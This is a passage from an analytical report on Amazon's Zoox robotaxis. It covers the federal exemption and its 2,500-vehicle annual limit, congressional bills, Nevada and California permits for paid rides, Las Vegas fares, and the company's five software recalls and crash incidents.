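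AV STEP was voluntary, whereas Zoox must follow the Operational Authorization while it runs vehicles under the exemption. Operators of robotaxis converted from compliant vehicles could have stayed out of AV STEP, and many might have, since they needed nothing from NHTSA and would have gained mainly public trust. The Operational Authorization places strict conditions on one company, while AV STEP might have covered much more of the industry or hardly any of it. NHTSA's July 2026 notice did not include AV STEP in its list of the agency's main work on automated vehicles since April 2025.

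### Changing the terms without public comment

The public had one chance to comment on Zoox's conditions. In its March 2026 request for comment, *Zoox* (2026), NHTSA asked what types of terms it should set and warned that it might change operational terms through later public letters. The notice contained no draft terms, so people could suggest in general what the conditions should cover but could not object to a particular speed or neighborhood.

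They will have no formal chance to do so later either. A Miami resident who had no reason to read about a Las Vegas taxi service in March may find that NHTSA has approved the vehicles for her street. She can petition the agency to modify or end the exemption, but that process is slow, and she would be asking NHTSA to reverse a decision it had already made. NHTSA and Zoox negotiate before the decision, and Zoox may ask the agency to keep parts of its evidence confidential, as it did with its application.

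The arrangement could also last a long time, because the vehicles Zoox builds before July 2028 may stay in service after that, and NHTSA can keep changing their operating terms by letter.

NHTSA has a fair answer to some of these objections. The public gets no federal comment period when a robotaxi converted from an ordinary car, such as Waymo's, enters a new city, so people who live where Zoox operates are no worse off. State and local regulators have their own procedures and know the streets better than NHTSA does. A full comment period for each change would also bring back the delays NHTSA was trying to avoid.

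Those arguments are strongest for changes that tighten the terms, because NHTSA shouldn't have to wait a month to take a dangerous vehicle off the road. They are weaker for a new city, higher speeds or driving in worse weather, where a delay of a few weeks costs Zoox some revenue and puts no one in danger. NHTSA could restrict operations at once and still post requests to expand them for a short comment period before it decides. The guidance neither prevents nor requires this. In its summary of the grant, NHTSA says that authorizations "may update and expand" as the technology matures, but doesn't mention that they may also be narrowed.

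News coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to mention a second Operational Authorization for Zoox. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the guidance commits NHTSA only to placing each authorization in the docket. NHTSA could post one there without announcing it, even if it mattered a great deal in one city.

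## The limit of 2,500 vehicles a year

Zoox can put no more than 2,500 new robotaxis into service in a year. Congress set that limit and only Congress can raise it, though NHTSA can use a letter to change where and when the robotaxis drive. Zoox had 105 vehicles on public roads in July 2026, so it is unlikely to reach the limit before the exemption expires in July 2028.

### What the limit counts

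The limit comes from section 30113(d) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. A manufacturer that seeks an exemption on the basis of equal safety qualifies only if it will sell no more than 2,500 of the exempted vehicles in the United States in "any 12-month period". The provision goes back to a part of the Safety Act that Congress added in 1968 and restated in 1972.

NHTSA could have set Zoox's limit lower than 2,500 vehicles a year but not higher, because a request for more than 2,500 is ineligible no matter how safe the vehicle is.

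The economic hardship exemption limits the size of the company but not the number of vehicles. It would still suit Zoox badly. *Part 555* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of the exemption rules, requires a hardship applicant to estimate when it will comply fully, either by changing the design or by ending production. Zoox designed its vehicle never to have a brake pedal, and as a subsidiary of Amazon it would struggle to claim hardship.

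Zoox asked for up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period of a two-year exemption, according to the Federal Register notice, and NHTSA agreed. The maximum by 31 July 2028 is therefore 5,000, the figure in the Transport Topics headline *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. NHTSA gave Nuro the same allowance in 2020.

Zoox cannot carry the unused part of its limit into the next year. If it adds 500 vehicles in the first year, it can still add only 2,500 in the second, for a total of 3,000. The limit applies to the number of vehicles added, not the size of the fleet, so a robotaxi that replaces a wrecked one counts toward the limit.

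Read literally, the statute's phrase "any 12-month period" applies the limit to every 12-month period, not only the two that start on 31 July. This could also matter if Zoox put 2,500 vehicles into service between May and July 2027 and another 2,500 between August and October. Each batch would fall in a different year of the exemption, but on this reading the statute would forbid adding 5,000 vehicles in six months.

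### When the limit would begin to bind

To reach the limit, Zoox would have to add 2,500 vehicles in one year, almost 24 times its July 2026 fleet. It had about 50 robotaxis in Las Vegas and San Francisco in November 2025 and 105 on public roads in July 2026, an increase of roughly seven a month. The table compares that pace with faster ones.

| Vehicles added per month | Total in 12 months | Share of the annual limit |
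|---|---|---|
| 7 (the recent pace) | 84 | 3% |
| 50 | 600 | 24% |
| 208 | about 2,500 | 100% |
| 833 (the factory's eventual target) | about 10,000 | 400% |

Zoox might not reach the limit even if it grew very fast. If it started at seven vehicles a month and doubled its output every four months, it would add about 260 in the first year of the exemption and a little over 2,000 in the second. Local permits and the operating areas that NHTSA approves will probably restrict the fleet before the limit does.

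The limit matters more for the factory. Zoox opened its first serial production plant, a 220,000-square-foot building in California, in June 2025, Just Auto reported. The company intends the plant to eventually build 10,000 vehicles a year. At that rate, it would use up a year's allowance in three months, and over two years it could build 20,000 vehicles, while the exemption allows 5,000. Zoox can start service in new cities and test demand under the limit, but it cannot run the plant at full capacity, and it has to choose machinery and suppliers well before it knows whether the law will change.

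### Vehicles built before the exemption

Until 31 July 2026, section 555.7(f) of NHTSA's regulations limited exemptions to vehicles "manufactured on and after the effective date". This would have excluded Zoox's existing fleet from the commercial exemption, because Zoox had built all 105 of its vehicles before that date. They were running under the demonstration exemption, which barred fares and was due to expire on 4 August.

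Under the old wording, Zoox would have had no vehicles in which it was allowed to charge fares. Building seven vehicles a month, it would have needed 15 months to produce a second fleet of the same size.

NHTSA solved this with an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the agency considers public comments. The rule, which NHTSA published on the same day as the grant, removes the restriction on the date of manufacture. In the rule's summary, NHTSA says the change brings the regulations into line with the Administrator's "statutory discretion" to decide which vehicles an exemption covers.

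The text of the statute supports the legal argument. Section 30113 lets NHTSA exempt "motor vehicles" from a standard and does not mention when they were built. NHTSA had added the restriction on build dates itself, so the agency could remove it, but the 2,500 limit is in the statute.

The change also affects companies other than Zoox. As Sidley pointed out, it allows a company to start production before it has an exemption. That could save months, since the manufacturer would have vehicles ready on the day of the grant. It could also put pressure on NHTSA, which may find it harder to refuse a company that has already built a thousand vehicles. However, the company would be taking a large risk, because the agency can choose whether to include earlier vehicles in the exemption. The Safety Act also still prohibits anyone from manufacturing a non-compliant vehicle for sale.

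The public could comment only after the rule took effect. NHTSA (2026) extended the comment deadline from 31 August to 30 September at the request of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group. The agency said it would then publish a final rule with any appropriate changes.

Axios reported that the exemption lets Zoox convert its demonstration fleet of 105 to paid service. Whether those vehicles use up part of the first year's 2,500 depends on what one counts:

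- **Sales.** The statutory limit is on vehicles sold, and NHTSA treats commercial deployment as a sale. The older vehicles first entered commercial service after 31 July 2026, so on this reading they count.
- **Production.** In its guidance, NHTSA asks applicants how many vehicles they want to produce "during the exemption's manufacturing period". Zoox had built the 105 before that period began, so on this reading they do not.

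The first reading is closer to the statute and probably the better one. NHTSA did not address the question in its announcement or its summary of the grant. The answer makes little difference for now, because 105 vehicles are about 4 percent of one year's allowance. It would matter more to a company that built thousands of vehicles before receiving an exemption.

### Expiry and renewal

Zoox may build exempted vehicles until 31 July 2028. It must file a complete renewal application at least 60 days earlier, by 1 June 2028, to keep the exemption in force while NHTSA decides.

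To renew the exemption, Zoox would have to submit a full new application, report how many exempted vehicles it had sold (here, put into service), and state whether it intended to comply with the standards when the exemption ended. NHTSA would publish a notice, invite comments and make the same findings on safety and the public interest. By then it would also have up to two years of Zoox's monthly reports, which it did not have in 2026. A renewal can last another two years, with the same annual limit, and the statute does not restrict how many times a company may renew.

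Zoox could keep building vehicles while it waited for NHTSA to decide on a renewal. General Motors could not build the Origin for commercial use while its application was pending, so a delay was as bad for it as a refusal. If Zoox applies for renewal on 1 June 2028 and NHTSA takes eleven months, as it did with the first application, the decision would come around the start of May 2029. Zoox could therefore keep building for nine months after the original end date, presumably still at no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

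Under the terms of the grant, if NHTSA refused, Zoox would have to stop building the exempted design but could keep using its existing vehicles for as long as they lasted. The demonstration exemption was stricter, since its end would have forced the fleet off public roads.

Zoox may not need a renewal. NHTSA is rewriting several of the standards for vehicles without drivers, and a vehicle that meets the revised standards would not need an exemption, so the annual limit would not apply to it.

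### Bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) is the bill that would help companies like Zoox most. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), it would set safety standards, let manufacturers build vehicles without manual controls and override state laws on automated vehicles.

A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee advanced the bill on 10 February 2026 by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had sponsored it with Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, as Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. She still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law eventually.

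The proposal to raise the limit is harder to confirm. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* attributes it to a separate draft by the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, which would allow 90,000 vehicles a year and extend exemptions to five years. The article wrongly gives the current maximum period as one year instead of two, so its other details may be unreliable. A limit of 90,000 would be 36 times the current one and nine times what Zoox's factory is meant to build, so it would not restrict Zoox in practice.

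Two other bills have moved further, but neither would help Zoox much. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389) by 48 votes to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. That version contained no major provisions on automated vehicles (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

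The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a five-year, $580 billion transport bill, has provisions on automated vehicles, but they cover only commercial motor vehicles such as trucks and buses. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee advanced the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. Its preemption clause only confirms that existing federal preemption on the safety of commercial motor vehicles also applies to automated ones. Peters and colleagues explain that the Transportation Committee handles the operation of commercial vehicles, while Energy and Commerce handles the design of all vehicles. The limit of 2,500 is therefore a matter for Energy and Commerce, which has not reached agreement on automated vehicles.

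Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants a national standard. In remarks the committee published as *Chairman Cruz*, he argued that inconsistent and often conflicting state laws make it hard for companies to expand across state lines. In June 2026 he hoped to include a section on automated vehicles in the Senate's transport bill, which the committee had not yet released. The Miami Herald reported that early discussions had focused on cars, but that Cruz had heard the Teamsters union wanted trucks included.

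Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act mainly argue that automated vehicles will save lives. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said the vehicles would reduce human error, which he blamed for most crashes. An industry group whose members include Waymo backs the bill, and unions oppose it. A higher limit would not help Waymo's current cars, which need no exemption, but preemption would help every robotaxi company that operates in more than one state.

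In testimony on 13 January, the Center for Auto Safety (2026) objected that an early draft of the bill would remove companies' accountability to state and local governments and allow commercial deployment without public notice or "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". It also said that companies would have to report less about crashes than NHTSA already requires and could hide the details.

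Bilirakis's argument is a good reason to want automated vehicles that drive well, but it does not show that any particular vehicle does. The center's objection is stronger as long as NHTSA has no performance requirements for driving software. For a converted robotaxi, state permits are often the only check on its driving before service starts, and preemption could remove that check before a federal one exists. The supporters' best answer is that the bill would create its own federal safety standards, so the dispute is about whether those standards would be strict enough and arrive in time.

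The limit of 2,500 vehicles a year restricts how many people a faulty design can harm while evidence about its safety is still coming in. But it is crude, because it treats a robotaxi that drives all day like a private car that sits in a garage, and it doesn't cover robotaxis converted from ordinary cars. A limit that rose with a company's safety record would make more sense than a fixed limit of 2,500 or 90,000 for every company.

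In June 2026 the House committee's leaders still hoped to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to the larger transport bill. News coverage up to early December does not appear to report another vote on it or any change to the limit. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will have to start again. It has had much narrower support so far than an earlier SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 3388). The earlier bill passed the House unanimously in 2017, but the Senate's version, the AV START Act (S. 1885), never reached the floor, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*.

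## Paid rides in Las Vegas and the permits needed in California

Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026, ten days after the federal exemption took effect. In San Francisco, its rides in the same kind of vehicle and under the same exemption were still free in December because state laws differ. Nevada licenses paid robotaxi service mainly through one agency, which had heard Zoox's case a year before NHTSA's decision. California splits licensing between two agencies, and Zoox needs another permit from each before it can charge.

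| Permission | Las Vegas | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| To use a vehicle without manual controls commercially | NHTSA exemption, in force since 31 July 2026 | The same exemption |
| To drive without a human driver | Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles approved testing in 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles: Zoox has a testing permit but needs a deployment permit |
| To carry passengers for money | Nevada Transportation Authority permit, in place by August 2026 | California Public Utilities Commission: Zoox has a pilot permit but needs a deployment permit |

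### Nevada's permit

Zoox's first approval in Nevada allowed it to drive the robotaxi but not to carry passengers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles let it test the vehicle on public roads, and from 16 June 2023 the robotaxi drove a one-mile loop near the company's Las Vegas headquarters, Electrek reported.

To carry the public, Zoox also needed a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA), the state agency that regulates passenger transport. Chapter 706B of Nevada's statutes has a special category for robotaxi operators, the "autonomous vehicle network company". According to the NTA's *Notice of Application* (2025), Zoox asked to serve a defined part of Clark County with no more than 100 vehicles in the first 12 months.

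While that application was pending, the Nevada Transportation Authority let Zoox operate on a smaller scale. Its *Order and Permit* (2025), dated 18 June, allowed "free rides only" and a fleet of up to 65 vehicles. At the time, NHTSA was still investigating whether the vehicles met federal standards.

By August 2025 the NTA had held a hearing on the full application. Its spokeswoman, Teri Williams, said the agency would issue the paid permit once Zoox submitted several compliance items the commissioners had requested at the hearing. Zoox could then run up to 100 vehicles, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox’s Las Vegas robotaxi service moved closer to reality with federal exemption*.

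Williams did not list the items, but they probably resembled the conditions the NTA set a year later for Tesla, Waymo and a company called Aviari, which applied under the same chapter. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) required those companies to do the following, among other things:

- provide inspection documents for their vehicles and keep the required insurance;
- submit their rates before offering rides to the public;
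- give the agency information about their customer apps;
- follow rules on accessibility, nondiscrimination and receipts;
- report crashes, and give first responders a 24-hour emergency contact.

Most of this would be familiar to an ordinary taxi company. The NTA also approves each company's operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its driving system is designed to work. But none of the listed requirements tests how well the software drives, so they do not fill the gap NHTSA acknowledged when it granted the exemption.

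The NTA probably completed Zoox's permit for paid rides only shortly before the launch. On 30 July 2026, Zoox was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet the requirements for paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive. In August, InsideEVs reported that Zoox had state permission to charge fares in Nevada. An earlier permit would have made little difference, because the federal demonstration exemption barred fares until the commercial exemption replaced it.

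### Fares and service in Las Vegas

Zoox announced on 5 August that paid service would begin on Monday 10 August. Fox Business' *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation* confirmed that it began as planned.

The fare combines a starting charge with charges for distance and time. Zoox would not disclose the amounts, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026), but said it wanted to compete with the "comfort" tier of other ride-hailing services, which offers newer and roomier cars. The Star's *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) put that tier at about 20 to 40 percent above a standard fare. Las Vegas Then and Now's *Zoox Robotaxis in Las Vegas*, a local guide whose author had taken several rides, found prices only a little higher than Uber's.

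Riders book in Zoox's app, which shows the price before they book. Zoox bases the price on the best available route and does not raise it if the vehicle takes a longer one, according to KTNV's *Zoox to begin charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas*. Taxes are extra, and fees may apply at places such as the airport, the Sphere and T-Mobile Arena. The Sphere and the arena have designated areas where the robotaxis stop.

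The federal terms also limit which trips Zoox can sell. Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s Zoox starts charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, said NHTSA had barred the vehicles from roads with speed limits above 45 mph and from driving in heavy rain, snow or thick leaves. The speed restriction rules out freeways, which a human taxi driver might use for a longer trip across the city. It matters less on the Strip, where most of Zoox's early customers were going.

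At first Zoox sold rides only between fixed stops. Mario Herger, who writes about automated driving, rode from the Aria resort to the Wynn on 5 September. It was his fifth Zoox ride and his first without an employee on board. Herger (2026), *Zoox Ride in Las Vegas from Aria to Wynn on 09/05/2026*, describes a service between a few set locations at a limited number of resorts.

Two days before Herger's ride, Zoox added its first airport, Harry Reid International, with trips to and from the Strip, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). The airport is probably the most useful stop for a Las Vegas taxi company. The NTA says that robotaxi companies need authorization from the Clark County Department of Aviation to serve it, even when it lies inside the area the state has approved.

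### The first four months of paid service

Zoox has published little about how the paid service is doing. Before it introduced fares, the company said it had carried nearly one million riders in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami since the free rides began in 2025. In December it still put the number at roughly one million (Maxwell, 2026, *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco*).

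The two figures are hard to reconcile with steady growth. A million riders between September 2025 and early August 2026 is about 3,000 a day, and at that rate the total would have passed 1.3 million by early December. Zoox may not have updated its figure, or may have rounded it heavily. Ridership may also have fallen once Las Vegas passengers had to pay. It is impossible to tell from the totals, because they combine one city where rides are paid with three where they are free. They also count people, so a family of four on one trip adds four riders but only one fare.

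Herger found that people still wanted rides after Zoox began charging for them, and the app repeatedly showed no vehicles available. This suggests strong demand, but it is one customer's experience in the first month, in a city full of tourists who may want to try a robotaxi once. The shortage could also reflect the small fleet. Zoox had about 100 vehicles across all its cities in August and has not said how many operate in Las Vegas.

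The NTA's limit of 100 vehicles could restrict Zoox in Las Vegas long before the federal limit of 2,500 a year does. If the limit's 12 months began in early August 2026, it would last until August 2027, halfway through the federal exemption. Zoox chose the number itself when it applied. On 20 August 2026 the NTA's commissioners unanimously approved up to 5,000 vehicles for Tesla in its first 12 months and up to 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari. These approvals came within two weeks of Zoox selling its first ride, and together they allow the three companies 70 times as many vehicles as Zoox in the same county.

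The state can also change its terms quickly, as it did with Tesla. A day before the commissioners' vote, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) reported that the regulator had allowed the company 10 cars, with a top speed of 45 mph and no airport pickups. That permit was probably interim, like Zoox's permit for 65 cars. Even the later approvals did not put any cars on the road immediately, because each company first had to meet the NTA's conditions.

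No reports have emerged of Nevada or Clark County suspending Zoox's paid service or cutting back its area between August and early December.

### California's two agencies

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and under what conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry passengers for hire. Each agency issues one kind of permit for trying out a robotaxi and another, called a deployment permit, for running it as a business. A company that holds only the two trial permits may carry passengers but may not charge them.

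Zoox has long been in the trial stage. In September 2020 it became the fourth company to receive the DMV's permit for driverless testing, after Waymo, Nuro and AutoX. According to VentureBeat's *Zoox gains approval to test autonomous vehicles without safety drivers in California* (2020), the permit covered two vehicles in part of Foster City, where Zoox has its headquarters. They could drive in fair weather, including light rain and fog, on streets with speed limits of up to 45 mph.

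Zoox applied to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for a driverless pilot permit on 19 July 2023. The current version, the CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2025), lets the company take part in two pilot programs, one with a human driver in the vehicle and one without. The permit expires on 21 December 2027.

Like NHTSA, the CPUC had rules that did not suit a robotaxi. These rules are in General Order 157-E, which governs charter carriers, including limousines and tour buses. The commission excused Zoox from three parts of the order. Zoox also asked to be excused from guidance that its vehicles must have commercial registration with the DMV. In its letter, Zoox (2025) argued that its service would be "functionally equivalent" to one that followed the order. Zoox made a similar argument to NHTSA about brake pedals and mirrors, and it has to make the argument again to each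 agency.

Neither trial permit is enough for paid service. Nuro, which now develops robotaxis as well as delivery vehicles, was in a similar position when it received a CPUC pilot permit for rides with a safety driver. Neither that permit nor Nuro's driverless testing permit from the DMV allowed paid public rides, according to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*.

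Zoox still lacked deployment permits from both California agencies when NHTSA granted the commercial exemption in July 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*). Consistent with this, Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, a tracker of the company's regular reports to the CPUC, lists the report for April to June 2026 under the pilot program.

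Waymo's recent expansion gives some idea of how long the two steps can take. In 2025 the DMV approved new areas for Waymo, including the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The CPUC approved the same areas at least seven months later, on 14 August 2026, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*. Zoox has no obvious reason to expect a faster answer, since it would be seeking its first deployment permits, for an unusual vehicle, while Waymo was already a paid operator expanding its territory.

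### San Francisco in December 2026

In December 2025, Zoox planned to introduce fares in Las Vegas in early 2026 and in the San Francisco Bay Area later that year, according to *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026* (Gerut, 2025). Fares began several months late in Las Vegas and had not begun in the Bay Area by early December 2026.

Neither California agency is reported to have issued Zoox a deployment permit by then. After the federal decision, the company told Levin only that it was "working closely with regulators" in both states. That could mean that a complete application was under review or that talks about one were at an early stage.

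Zoox has kept expanding in San Francisco without charging fares. On 7 December Maxwell reported that the company had added eight neighborhoods: Parkmerced, Bayview, the Sunset, the Richmond, West Portal, the Presidio, the Haight and Bernal Heights. The service now covers much of the city and runs from 7 am to 2 am every day. In the new areas it is open only to members of the Zoox Explorers program, and Zoox has given no date for opening it to everyone. People without access can take a free loop ride from the company's lounge in Union Square.

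California's ban on fares is an indirect safety measure. Charging a fare doesn't change the risk to passengers or to cyclists beside the vehicle. But the ban makes Zoox bear the full cost of every trip, which discourages it from putting thousands of vehicles on the road before the agencies have finished their reviews. This limit is looser for Zoox than it might be for a small start-up, because its owner, Amazon, can afford to give rides away for years if it expects to earn the money back.

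Still, Zoox has reason to want the permits soon. It recently leased two more industrial buildings in Hayward, totaling over 350,000 square feet, which more than doubles the space of its existing factory there. Those buildings might produce more vehicles than Zoox could use in Las Vegas alone, where the limit is 100.

### Fares in other cities

Las Vegas was still the only city where Zoox charged fares. The company expects to introduce fares elsewhere eventually but gave no dates when it announced the Las Vegas launch. It had been carrying riders in Austin and Miami for free as part of its testing. The Next Web's *Zoox will start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* reported that the company still needed state approvals before it could expand paid service outside Las Vegas.

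Zoox began operating in Santa Monica in November 2026 with rides for its employees, and planned to open a public waitlist afterwards (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*). Zoox would need the same two California deployment permits to charge fares there as in San Francisco.

### State control or one national rule

Zoox may charge fares in Nevada but not in California, although it uses the same vehicle in Las Vegas and San Francisco. For a company that wants to operate nationwide, this difference is a good argument for a single rule. Levin described the present system as a patchwork of state and local laws that robotaxi companies have to navigate.

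The states also duplicate some of NHTSA's work. If Zoox wanted to extend its Las Vegas service to a suburb outside the federal map, it would need a modified Operational Authorization from NHTSA. The NTA requires Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to get its approval before they change their areas or operating conditions, and it presumably expects the same of Zoox. If the two agencies reached different decisions, Zoox would have to follow the narrower one. A second review may catch more mistakes, but it makes the process longer.

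The case for state control is that much of what Nevada and California regulate has little to do with a car's design. NHTSA does not set taxi fares or decide which curb a robotaxi may use at the Las Vegas airport, and it has little reason to track which fire station needs Zoox's emergency number. If Congress overrode every state rule on robotaxis, someone would still have to do these jobs, and a federal agency would probably do them worse.

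States can also set conditions on robotaxis that the terms of NHTSA's exemption do not cover. Nevada, for example, briefly limited Tesla to 10 cars, whereas the federal limit of 2,500 applies only to exempted vehicles. Kristopher Sanchez, director of Nevada's Department of Business and Industry, said he supported adjusting the state's rules as these companies grow, so that public safety stays "a central consideration".

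The services also differ. In September Zoox was running between a handful of resort entrances in Las Vegas, while in San Francisco it had let riders choose any address in its service area since the previous autumn. A regulator could reasonably ask for more evidence before allowing paid rides across much of San Francisco than along the Strip. But this only partly justifies California's system, because the state already lets Zoox carry passengers there for free. If the agencies doubt that the vehicles can handle those streets, they should restrict the free rides as well.

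A sensible division would leave fares, insurance, airports and emergency contacts to the states and have NHTSA set a minimum standard for driving. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, told Fox Business on the day paid rides began that automated vehicles need regulation. Until NHTSA sets such a standard, most of that regulation will have to come from individual states.

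## Zoox's crashes, recalls and safety evidence

Zoox recalled its driving software five times between March 2025 and July 2026. The recall documents record a few injuries and no deaths. They do not show whether Zoox's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers. Outside researchers could not work that out because Zoox, unlike Waymo, does not voluntarily publish its driverless mileage.

### Five software recalls

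Zoox owns every vehicle that runs its software, so it can repair the whole fleet with an update. In four of the five recalls, it had finished the repair before filing, so the filing served mainly as a public record of the fault. Zoox itself wrote the accounts of events in these filings.

| Date Zoox reported the recall | Vehicles | Fault in the software | Injuries | Repair complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
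| 13 March 2025 | 258 | Braked too hard near cyclists and motorcyclists | Three | 7 November 2024 |
| 1 May 2025 | 270 | Misjudged cars edging out of driveways, at speeds above 40 mph | None | 17 April 2025 |
| 22 May 2025 | 270 | Could lose track of a person lying beside a stopped vehicle | Minor | 21 May 2025 |
| 22 December 2025 | 332 | Crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections | None | 19 December 2025 |
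| 8 July 2026 | 105 | Could fail to detect heavy smoke | None | 15 July 2026 |

The 2025 recalls covered both Zoox's robotaxis and ordinary cars that it had fitted with its system and ran with a safety driver. The July 2026 recall left out that test fleet, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls robotaxis after incident at smoky scene of fire* (2026), so the drop from 332 vehicles to 105 does not mean that the fleet shrank.

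The braking recall began with two crashes in April 2024 involving Toyota Highlanders from Zoox's test fleet. In Las Vegas, a Highlander braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was speeding up, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Highlander. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcyclist ran into the car. When NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May 2024, it noted that both crashes had caused minor injuries.

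In its closing summary, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA found that Zoox's vehicles had contributed to four collisions, not just those two, and that three of the four caused injuries. Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Zoox updated the test cars in July 2024 and the robotaxis in November. In the chronology that NHTSA published with the recall, the company said that neither fault had occurred on a driverless robotaxi. It had also argued that the faults were not safety defects, because the situations were unlikely and the harm was slight. It filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position", so this is the only one of the five cases in which the agency clearly had to press Zoox to act.

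The second recall followed a collision between an empty robotaxi and a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox traced the fault to how its software predicted the movements of other cars. If a car crept out of a driveway toward the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could be too confident that it would keep coming. The robotaxi then planned its path around that prediction, leaving it too little time to avoid a crash. Zoox halted all driverless operations after the collision. Two days later it restarted them in areas where speeds stayed below 40 mph, and it resumed the rest after updating the software.

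A month later, on 8 May, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped, empty robotaxi and fell next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying in certain spots beside the vehicle when the vehicle was moving at less than 0.5 meters per second, about 1 mph. This is probably the most worrying of the five faults, because a robotaxi that moved off without noticing someone on the ground could have done the kind of harm that Cruise's robotaxi did in 2023. Zoox again stopped all driverless operations, for 13 days.

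The lane-crossing fault took much longer to fix. On 26 August 2025 a robotaxi made a wide right turn, partly entered the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December Zoox had found 62 unnecessary crossings, about four a week, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). The causes included mislabeled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. None of the crossings led to a collision. Zoox fixed some of the causes in an update on 7 November and more in another on 19 December. It opened its Las Vegas service to the public on 10 September, so it was carrying passengers for most of this time, and its chronology lists no pause in operations.

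On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into the scene of an active fire. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had yet marked it off with cones. The robotaxi braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote assistant guided it back out, and emergency crews put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that it had found no other event of this kind. Until new software was ready, the company strengthened its existing measures to keep vehicles away from fires. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* placed the event in Las Vegas.

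None of the five faults was related to the missing brake pedal or mirrors. The two Highlanders in the 2024 crashes had full manual controls and a trained person in the driver's seat, and the motorcyclists still hit them. This supports NHTSA's view that removing the equipment did not make the vehicle less safe. It also means most of the known risk lies in the software, which the agency could not hold to any required level of performance when it granted the exemption.

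### The July 2026 letter on emergency scenes

Other companies' vehicles, like Zoox's, had trouble at emergency scenes. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote to all developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison pointed out that human drivers who do this can face fines or jail.

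In the letter, Morrison rejected the common industry defense that such scenes are rare "edge cases" no developer can fully prepare for. He called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". He told developers to put their resources into fixing the problem immediately and to bring their solutions to meetings that NHTSA would schedule by the end of July. He also warned that the agency would keep using its enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety concerns.

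Zoox's safety committee decided on the smoke recall on 7 July, the day before Morrison's letter, which suggests that, contrary to some reports, the recall was not a response to the letter. But Zoox had been discussing the fire with NHTSA since late June, so it probably knew what the agency thought.

The letter is not binding. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) points out that it names no company and sets no performance standard, so a developer cannot know when it has done enough. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, would add specific duties with civil penalties. Companies would have to run an emergency hotline that responds within 30 seconds and give every local first responder agency a guide to their vehicles. Authorities could order robotaxis to stay out of an area for up to 72 hours, and the vehicles would have two minutes to comply. NHTSA would have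 two years to set minimum standards for how the vehicles behave around emergency crews.

An order to avoid the area might not have helped on 20 June, because the Zoox robotaxi arrived before the crews had set out cones. In the first minutes of a fire, the vehicle has to recognize smoke by itself, and only the bill's performance standards would address that ability.

### Crash reports without mileage

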